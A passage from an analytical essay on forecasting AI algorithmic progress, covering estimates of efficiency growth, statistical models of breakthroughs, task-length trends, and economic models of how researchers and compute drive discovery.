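Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle of Harvard have bet on a narrower event, whether Transformers will still dominate on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that they would, and Rush bet that they would not. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that mirrors the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on that date.

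Rush already expected to lose when Potts (2022) interviewed him for a *Podcast episode*. He argued that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip makers may then build the Transformer into their hardware, which makes rival architectures harder to try. He had taken the "no" side because he was optimistic about small laboratories. He had also recently prepared a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way.

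If Rush is right about these obstacles, a better idea can arrive years before the field adopts it, and only the adoption is visible. His argument also suggests that each success lowers the rate of replacement, because the winner attracts the money, hardware and engineering that a rival would need.

The wording leaves room for dispute. A trader who asked Rush reported that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialized sub-networks, counts as a Transformer if its experts are Transformers. Hybrid models, which combine attention with other ways of processing a sequence, are harder to classify. According to Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), hybrids can now match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks. This ambiguity may partly explain why Manifold's traders gave a 64% chance while 19 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus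 (2024) at one point gave 98% on a similar question. The two figures may also come from different dates.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks likely to win unless the two men count hybrids as a new architecture. His win would be modest evidence about the future. The Transformer will have gone nine and a half years without a replacement, but a run that long would still happen 5% of the time if replacements came every 3.2 years on average. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that someone will find an architecture as far ahead of the Transformer as the Transformer was of the LSTM. Altman gave no date, so his bet is compatible with almost any rate of replacement.

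The wager also covers only one kind of decisive insight, a new architecture. Reasoning models, for example, mostly keep the Transformer and change how developers train it. Frankle could win even if the field had produced a decisive insight every year since 2022, as long as none was a new architecture.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Continuous measures avoid the question of what counts as a breakthrough. Most of them treat algorithmic progress as whatever compute cannot explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technical progress in a whole economy, as the growth left over after they have accounted for labor and capital. If *C* is a model's capability and *T* its training compute, the conventional equation is

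$$C = A \cdot T$$

and algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is simply *C*/*T*. Anything that raises capability without raising compute ends up in *A*, including better data and mistakes in the compute figures.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and error on standard texts. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

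$$L = \frac{a}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Here *Y* is the year of publication, and the equation treats better methods as equivalent to giving each model more parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$. The paper compares about 90 versions of the equation and uses the one that best predicted models left out of the fit. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8× a year.

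This method cannot detect a decisive insight, because the equation assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate. The equation would produce a smooth exponential even if all the progress had come in two jumps. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well.

Newer figures are mostly higher and less certain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The error bars on the estimates it collects run from 1.1× to 300×. It also reports an objection to Ho's earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. According to Parker Whitfill, correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

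A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Small samples can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 244-million-fold (5¹²) improvement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines the slopes for many capability levels and estimates that the compute needed halves every two months. That figure describes how quickly others can match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers.

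An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates of the halving time. The 2024 study's measurement of training gives 8 months. A guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 6 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives 7½ months for running finished models, based on a gain of about 3× a year that it infers from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Because these estimates concern different quantities, their close agreement is surprising and only weakly supports any one number.

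According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies suggest that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year but cannot rule out rates from 2× to 6×. The report adds that progress at the upper end could let models reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That projection is too low for the upper end, since 6× a year compounds to about 1,300× over four years. A gain of 10–100× over the same period corresponds to only 1.8–3.2× a year.

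### Where the gains came from

An efficiency curve could rise because researchers make many small discoveries or a few large ones. To find out which, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results from small models to 2023 compute levels. They accounted for an efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×. The switch from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer contributed 352×, the Chinchilla rule 3.7×, and all the other changes they included a combined 2.6× or so.

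On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, Chinchilla for 16% and everything else for 12%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long stretches of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They also found that small improvements overlap. In small models, the separate gains from the changes they tested, including the Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the changes together delivered 7.9×.

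The Transformer's share is extrapolated from experiments that used at most around 10¹⁸ operations, and only 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, to the 10²² operations that the 2023 figure applies to. A small error in the estimated rate at which the LSTM improves with scale would change the 352× figure considerably. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The study also leaves out training after the initial phase, which gives reasoning models most of their advantage.

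Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, could explain the remaining gap of 6.5×. Ho thinks it may account for most recent progress. He points out that gains of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Developers now filter training text carefully and have larger models write some of it. If Ho is right, much of the efficiency curve reflects steady spending on data, which is easier to forecast than ideas about architecture.

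The timing of the Transformer's gains is even more revealing than their size. The same comparison gave about 77× at the compute of 2017 and 352× at the compute of 2023. The efficiency curve therefore kept rising for six years partly on an idea that researchers already had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme alternative to the conventional equation:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

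In this version, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose that one insight raises *A* far above the compute then available and that nobody has another. As long as *T* is below *A*, capability equals *T*², and the measured efficiency *C*/*T* equals *T*. Efficiency would then appear to grow as fast as compute, about 4× a year at the pace Gundlach and colleagues cite, without any new ideas. This growth would stop when *T* reached *A*.

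The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with two baselines. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at 2×, which is zero growth. A forecaster who extends the LSTM-based curve is mainly predicting that companies will keep adding computing power.

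Compute may not be the whole explanation, since Ho notes that capabilities improved during the year before his article without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data probably explains the improvement. Increasing scale may also have led researchers to ideas that benefit from it. If so, a field short of compute might turn to different ideas instead of running out of them.

### Smooth curves from random gains

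Even without help from compute, enough random discoveries make a smooth curve. If gains arrive as a Poisson process at *m* a year and each multiplies efficiency by the same factor, the logarithm of a year's total gain has a standard deviation of 1/√*m* times its mean, or 10% of the mean with 100 gains a year and 50% with four.

If efficiency triples each year on average through an average of 100 gains of about 1.1% each, it would grow between 2.7× and 3.3× in a typical year. If it triples through an average of four gains of 32% each, the range would be 1.7× to 5.2×. Measurement error in the efficiency estimates is larger than either range, so we cannot tell from the data which kind of process produced the efficiency curve.

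Real gains are not equal in size, which makes progress less regular. If *x* is the size of a gain on the logarithmic scale, the relative spread becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{E[x^2]}}{E[x]}$$

where *E* denotes an average. The second factor is 1 when all gains are equal and grows as the sizes become more uneven.

Gundlach and colleagues' shares show roughly how uneven the gains were. If ten other changes split the remaining 12% equally, the gains from 2012 to 2023 had the same spread as 1.8 equal gains would have, or about 74%. The number of other changes hardly matters, because the Transformer's share dominates the sum of squares, so a curve with hundreds of contributions can be as unpredictable as one with two. On these figures, someone in 2012 who knew the average rate exactly could easily have been wrong about the total, on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of two or more.

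The square-root rule fails when the tails are very heavy. If the chance of a gain larger than *x* falls only as *x*^−1.5, the average size is finite but the variance is infinite, and 100 times as many gains reduce the spread of the average by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. A forecaster would also learn little from a long run of small gains about the largest one still to come, since the average keeps depending on rare events that may not have happened yet.

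A fitted curve can also hide a large jump. At 2.8× a year, a 77× gain equals about four years of ordinary progress. But laboratories adopted the Transformer at different times, so fitting one line through hundreds of their models makes a sudden improvement look like several years of steady growth.

### Tests for jumps

Benchmark records offer a more direct test, because each has a date and a size. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Even the best-documented benchmark had only 13 improvements, so they first developed their method on 1,731 records in 25 categories of video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible.

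Their model predicts the size of a record improvement from its place in the sequence:

$$\log(\text{size}_t) = \alpha + \beta \log t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *t* is the number of the record, α and β describe the benchmark's trend, and ε is random variation. For machine learning, the size of an improvement is the change in the log-odds of an error. On this scale, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% counts about as much as cutting it from 20% to 11%. The estimate of β is about −0.5, so a benchmark's 16th improvement is typically a quarter the size of its first. In speedrunning, β is close to −1, which implies much faster diminishing returns.

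The random part measures how much improvements vary in size. Its standard deviation is about 1, so within the middle 95% of improvements at any stage, the largest is about 54 times the smallest. An improvement ten times the usual size should occur about once in 50 records, so a benchmark with 13 improvements would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one.

Gains that vary this much in size raise the relative spread by a factor of about 1.65, from 10% to 16% with 100 gains a year and from 50% to 82% with four. The variation in size is much less extreme than the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found, perhaps because benchmark records don't separate causes. The Transformer would have produced a string of records as people enlarged and tuned it, instead of a single very large one.

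The timing of the records is more direct evidence on whether discovery is like random search. If each attempt is a random draw from a fixed pool of possible results, a record that 10% of the pool would beat takes ten more attempts to beat on average. The next record is typically one that 5% would beat, which takes 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that if researchers also make attempts at a steady pace, the gaps between records grow in the long run by a factor of about 2.7 each time.

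The gaps in both datasets were roughly constant or grew slowly, which rules out that model. Either the number of attempts grew exponentially or the pool kept improving as people learned from earlier records. As Erdil and Sevilla point out, a model that lets both vary could fit almost any history, so it explains little.

Trends in speedrun records can also break. In a few categories, a slow series of records suddenly sped up, presumably because a player found a new route or trick. None of the 25 series had two clear breaks, so Erdil and Sevilla could not test any theory of when breaks occur. The same shortage of events limits the count of AI breakthroughs.

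Evidence from other algorithms is mixed. In a 2013 review quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace examined several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of optimization problem. She found that improvements were mostly incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years", but warned that her cases probably overrepresent fields that were improving quickly. Sherry and Thompson later surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and, as Ho and colleagues describe, found that many had stagnated while others improved enormously. A smooth average across fields can therefore hide decades without progress in a typical field.

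The NanoGPT speedrun combines dated breakthroughs with an efficiency curve. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Each record comes with its code and training curves. Gundlach analyzed the results in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which is separate from the study he led. He found that nearly all the savings came from doing fewer calculations, while faster software contributed only about 1.1×. Changes to the architecture made up the largest share of the savings.

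The total saving was roughly 30×. Gundlach spreads it over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019, because the contest's starting point resembles GPT-2, and gets 1.6× a year. Spread over the roughly two years the contest has run, the same saving would be more than 5× a year. Much of it probably came from contestants applying methods that others had published since 2019, so the contest's dates are a better guide to when ideas were applied than to when they were discovered.

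In the speedrun with a larger model, the great majority of records beat the previous one by only a modest factor. Gundlach takes this as support for his view that a few great algorithms account for most progress. But the speedrun fixes the model's size and training data, so it leaves out the changes that mattered most in his earlier study, whose gains grow with scale. Its records show refinement between decisive insights. The two studies also agree less than their averages suggest. For 2019 to 2023, the years they share, the earlier experiments give a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average pace implies 6.77×.

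According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sudden large and broad improvements in algorithms "are rare but cannot be ruled out". This claim rests mainly on statistical models of benchmark records, and Erdil and Sevilla use almost the same words in their conclusion, so the two statements are close to one piece of evidence. The report also describes conceptual breakthroughs as hard to predict because data on them is scarce. It adds that an important idea might take many years to affect general-purpose AI, since developers have to adapt it to existing hardware and may see little benefit at small scale.

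The 2026 edition addresses the matter through four OECD scenarios for 2030. Progress stalls in one, possibly because no major algorithmic breakthrough occurs, and accelerates in another, partly because several do. The report considers both plausible, along with the two intermediate scenarios of slower and steady progress.

### The task-length trend

The steadiest curve in AI is the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level. At an 80% success rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models went from tasks of a few seconds in 2019 to 30 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months for six years. METR has since found a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months, at a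 50% success rate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

A steady trend like this doesn't by itself show that insights arrive steadily, because it also reflects everything else that improves a model. Suppose for simplicity that task length depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The 2026 safety report puts the growth of training compute at 5× a year. If efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 15×, and training compute accounts for 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows 10× a year, training compute accounts for 41%.

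Both splits fit a doubling time of seven months equally well, but they give different forecasts if insights stop coming. If efficiency stayed constant while compute kept growing 5× a year, the doubling time would lengthen to 12 months under the first split and 17 under the second. Neither factor has stopped during the trend while the other continued, so the data can't show which split is right. If some efficiency gains appear only as compute grows, the two factors can't vary separately.

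The recent speed-up has the same problem. A drop in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 could reflect a decisive insight, such as the training methods behind reasoning models. It could also come from companies spending more compute on that training, from AI systems helping to write the code, or from METR's move to newer and harder tasks. The different success rates also complicate the comparison.

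Companies also combine many improvements in each model they release. A method that doubled task length at once would put a model seven months ahead of the old trend, but a reader of the curve would see only one good release. The reader could not tell whether the gain came from one method or several, or whether a method behind it was already a year old.

Particular abilities also do not improve as steadily as the average. The 2026 report describes models suddenly getting much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, although overall performance was improving gradually. This small change in method required no new training, and a forecaster watching only the average would have had no reason to expect the jump.

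## Whether more researchers and compute bring insights sooner

An efficiency curve shows how fast methods have improved, but a company deciding how many researchers to hire needs to know how much faster they would improve with more people or chips. Economists study this with an idea production function, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

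$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\eta}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research effort (researchers, compute for experiments, or a mixture) and θ is a constant.

The exponent η measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles progress if η is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if η is 0.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for the same result. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

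Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, θ*A*^(−β)*E*^η. This rate stays constant only if *A*^β and *E*^η grow equally fast. Writing $g_A$ and $g_E$ for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, that means $\beta g_A = \eta g_E$, so

$$g_A = \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,g_E = r\,g_E$$

If efficiency grows faster than this pace, ideas get harder to find more quickly than effort rises, and growth slows back toward it. Slower growth speeds up toward the same pace. The ratio *r* is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. With *r* = 1.386, effort that doubles every 2 years doubles efficiency about every 1.4 years. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.65 times as much effort as the one before, but progress can be steady because effort keeps growing.

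### What extra effort does to the wait

If the typical size of a gain stays the same, the arrival rate of insights, λ, is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency. Steady growth in effort then produces a constant number of insights per calendar year and a falling number per researcher-year. In this model, the yearly number stays constant only while effort keeps growing at the same pace.

Suppose a field's effort normally doubles every two years. If the field doubles its effort overnight and then continues growing at the same rate, its effort will stay two years ahead of schedule. In the long run its efficiency will also be two years ahead, whatever the value of *r*. At 0.2 decisive insights a year, the extra effort adds 0.4 expected insights in total.

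How soon those gains come depends on the individual values of the exponents η and β, and published values differ widely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use η = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses η = 0.40 and β = 0.32. The ratios η/β are similar, at 1.39 and 1.25. The table shows the median wait for the next decisive insight under each pair, in years, with the 80% interval in parentheses. Each case starts from a rate of 0.2 insights a year.

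| Research effort | η = 1.40, β = 1.01 | η = 0.40, β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every two years | 3.5 (0.5–11.5) | 3.5 (0.5–11.5) |
| Doubles overnight, then grows as before | 2.0 (0.2–9.5) | 2.8 (0.4–10) |
| Stops growing | 9.0 (0.6–550) | 4.4 (0.5–28) |

In this model, more effort brings insights sooner, but even doubling effort overnight lowers the upper end of the interval by only about two years. The effect is much larger if effort stops growing. With the higher exponents, each doubling of efficiency then takes about twice as long as the last, and the next insight might not come for centuries.

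### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that the same rate of progress takes more and more research in fields from farming to drug development. In the economy as a whole, research productivity, meaning growth divided by research effort, halves roughly every 13 years. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.32 for the US economy, and Epoch AI's replication gives 0.25.

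Research productivity can fall even when *r* is high. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over that period while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5.

Software data are scarcer. The best series comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its play and how many tests they ran to find it. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses these records to estimate *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For other kinds of software, researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of authors publishing on the subject. Epoch AI acknowledges that each resulting estimate amounts to updating a prior belief on one data point, which makes it impossible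 to check whether the equation fits.

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), adding language models and measuring effort by the number of papers. The table gives the 90% intervals for *r*; the chess interval is calculated from the standard error.

| Field | *Estimating Idea Production* | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.58–1.07 | |
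| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1.28–6.90 | |
| Linear programming | 0.25–3.10 | |

For language models, this range means that effort doubling every two years would double efficiency every 7 to 22 months. The true uncertainty is wider, because the intervals assume that effort and efficiency are measured accurately. Measuring effort by papers on language processing leaves out ideas from neighboring fields, such as the shortcut links between layers that the Transformer took from computer vision. Counting a wider and slower-growing group of researchers would raise *r*, since the same gains would follow from fewer doublings of effort.

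Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort directly at OpenAI. From late 2022, its compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×, and they gave compute two-thirds of the weight. With efficiency growing 3× a year, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. But Ho's later 80% interval for efficiency growth runs from 2× to 50× a year, which would put *r* anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 with the same data on effort.

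The separate exponents are even less certain than their ratio. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 and 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields. An η of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which would require researchers to help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still roughly right. The uncertainty in the exponents is a serious problem for forecasting the next few years, because they determine how quickly the arrival rate responds to a change in effort.

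### Linear knowledge and exponential research

A much broader study suggests that research as a whole resembles the steady state of this model. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, analyzed the citation networks of 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million US patents. Their index of knowledge measures how much the pattern of citations reduces the randomness of the network. Publications grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly. When they fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the first 70% of the record, the straight line described the data better. About 9% of publications accounted for 91% of the index.

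The growth rate of a field's index often changed at particular points, and such changes were more likely when the field had produced a highly disruptive paper. Between changes, growth stayed close to linear. Kang and colleagues infer that breakthroughs may arrive at more regular intervals than people had assumed.

Linear growth in this index is compatible with exponential growth in AI efficiency. If each unit of knowledge multiplies efficiency by the same factor, adding knowledge at a constant rate gives a straight line on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for efficiency. Either pattern would mean that a rapidly growing research community produces insights at a roughly constant pace.

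The index is new, and it counts citations without considering the papers' content. Kang and colleagues also found no significant change since 1960 in how long 61 conjectures stayed open before they were proved. That list leaves out unsolved conjectures, so it has the same selection problem as the first forecasts for P versus NP. The link between changes in speed and breakthroughs is also hard to apply to AI, because it relies on a citation measure of disruptiveness, and the Transformer paper scores near zero on a similar measure.

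### Compute as the only input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite simplification and leave researchers out. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they assume that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, and that the length of task a model can complete depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If experimental and training compute both grow in step with total research spending, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

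They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows around 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

As a test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with a single set of methods. Task length rose with training compute at nearly the same rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. This supports the assumption about how compute affects a finished model. It does not show that experimental compute determines how fast researchers find new methods, because the methods were fixed.

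Events since then fit the theory poorly. METR's estimate of the doubling time for task length has fallen from seven months to 3.6. In this model, that requires the logarithm of compute to grow almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, close to OpenAI's earlier pace. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, and METR has changed its tasks, but compute growth alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration.

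Past discoveries also needed little compute. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogs 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the single machine used, with eight graphics chips, could do in less than six days at full speed. One Nvidia H100 chip could do the same work in about 11 hours.

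Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to develop, since they only performed the same calculations more efficiently. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Training compute for notable models grew faster, at about 4.1× a year, so the experiments behind new ideas have become smaller relative to the largest training runs. Barnett calculates that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

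These figures understate the compute that discovery requires. They cover only the successful experiments in the original papers and leave out failures, earlier work, later tests at large scale and whatever companies kept secret. Someone may be able to find an idea like the Transformer with eight chips, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so the field needed far more compute to learn how useful it was. Compute may therefore limit how soon people recognize a decisive insight more than how soon somebody has it.

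### Whether labor can replace compute

Most researchers think that progress needs both people and chips. The question is how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists describe this with a formula that combines compute *K* and labor *L* into effective effort:

$$E = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however much labor is added. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. The cap drops quickly as σ falls. The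 table assumes that compute and labor start with equal weights and that compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× the labor | Effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2× | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between compute and employees. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and labor are good substitutes. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58.

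They then measured compute instead by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is the relevant measure if researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew. With this definition, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

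The data cannot show which definition is right. For every company and year, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the equation for frontier experiments, so the assumption partly produces the near-zero estimate. They warn that this version of the equation could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

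Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, which is some evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution (σ) between raw compute and research labor. If the two were strong complements, labor should long ago have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips added almost nothing. The argument is weaker for frontier experiments, because the number of them per researcher has changed much less.

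The value of σ matters more now that AI systems do part of the research, because companies can get labor by running models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity could run models equivalent to 2 million to 200 million researchers if models reached expert level at today's running costs. Under full automation, effort would rise in proportion to efficiency. With exponents of 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

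This result reverses if σ is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Extra labor alone then has only a third of the effect, so the effective η falls from 1.40 to 0.47 and each doubling takes 46% longer than the last. Automation would speed up research at first, but the feedback would fade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labor replaces human labor and leaves the role of experimental compute to later research.

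Extrapolating to such workforces is also risky because economists tested the idea production function on economies whose research grew by a few percent a year. Taken literally, the function implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once. In practice, some ideas depend on earlier results, and a large training run can take three months regardless of how many researchers there are.

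### Why compute and labor are hard to separate

Compute and staff grew together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. Suppose a company's efficiency grew 3× a year while its compute grew 3.7× and its staff grew 2.3×. Compute alone could explain this growth, with a return of 0.85 doublings of efficiency per doubling of compute. Staff alone could explain it equally well, with a return of 1.29 doublings per doubling of staff, and so could any weighted average of the two. But if the company stopped buying chips and continued hiring, efficiency would eventually stop growing under the first explanation and keep tripling every year under the second.

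The data would need to include periods when one input sped up or slowed down without the other. More years of the same steady growth would not help. Chan and colleagues add that some gains, such as the Transformer, exist only because compute grew, so estimates of *r* from the past decade are probably too high for a future with fixed compute. But most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after initial training, and omissions like this bias them downward.

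Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would separate the effect of compute from that of researchers, but only for discoveries a team can make during the study. A trial on small models could miss ideas that are useful only at large scale. Testing those would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford.

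### Concentration and the supply of new ideas

The production function counts researchers but doesn't account for whether they are exploring different ideas. This matters if Lu and colleagues are right that each breakthrough uses up the variety the next one needs.

Across 7.2 million computer-science papers, citations and attention both became more concentrated after 2017. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55%, while systems research and theory shrank. Of the 918,862 times a researcher changed subfield, 54% ended in AI.

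Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant into AI as mid-career. However, they measure age from a person's first publication, and the chance of moving into AI peaks almost 32 years after that. Many of the migrants would then be senior people who had left their earlier expertise behind. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgments also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, across 73,089 reviews.

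Lu and colleagues base their central claim on the number of ideas in circulation, which they measure by counting nouns. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this number for each of three periods, before 2012, 2012–2017 and after 2017. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but toward the end of each cycle the count fell below the curve. The shortfall was small after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. They found a similar pattern in structural biology after the introduction of a new form of electron microscopy and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold.

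These fits are weak evidence of a trend across cycles. Each curve has six adjustable parameters, and the AlexNet cycle has only about six yearly counts, so a good fit is almost guaranteed. The recent decline is also uncertain because it covers so few years. A noun counts as an idea only if it appears in two successive years, and the database is from December 2025, so late additions to the 2025 record could still raise the most recent counts.

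Thomas Kuhn's account of science also predicts convergence. In his "normal science," researchers share a framework and work out its consequences, which can be more efficient than everyone starting from different assumptions. Lu and colleagues accept this but argue that a field can exploit its framework and still keep enough variety to produce a successor to it.

AI's history has examples for both sides. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they took over, so a field that had dropped them entirely would have lost its most important idea. But large language models came directly from concentrated work on the Transformer, so convergence helped produce that breakthrough. The gap between the Transformer and large language models was also no longer than the gap before the Transformer, although researchers' attention had narrowed. Lu and colleagues show convincingly that this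 narrowing happened, but they don't measure whether it delayed any breakthrough.

Suppose the arrival rate of decisive insights is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power η. If η falls as a field converges, recent growth in the number of AI researchers will raise that rate less than proportionally. A tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the arrival rate by 10 if η is 1, but by only about 3.2 if η is 0.5.

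### From average progress to rare insights

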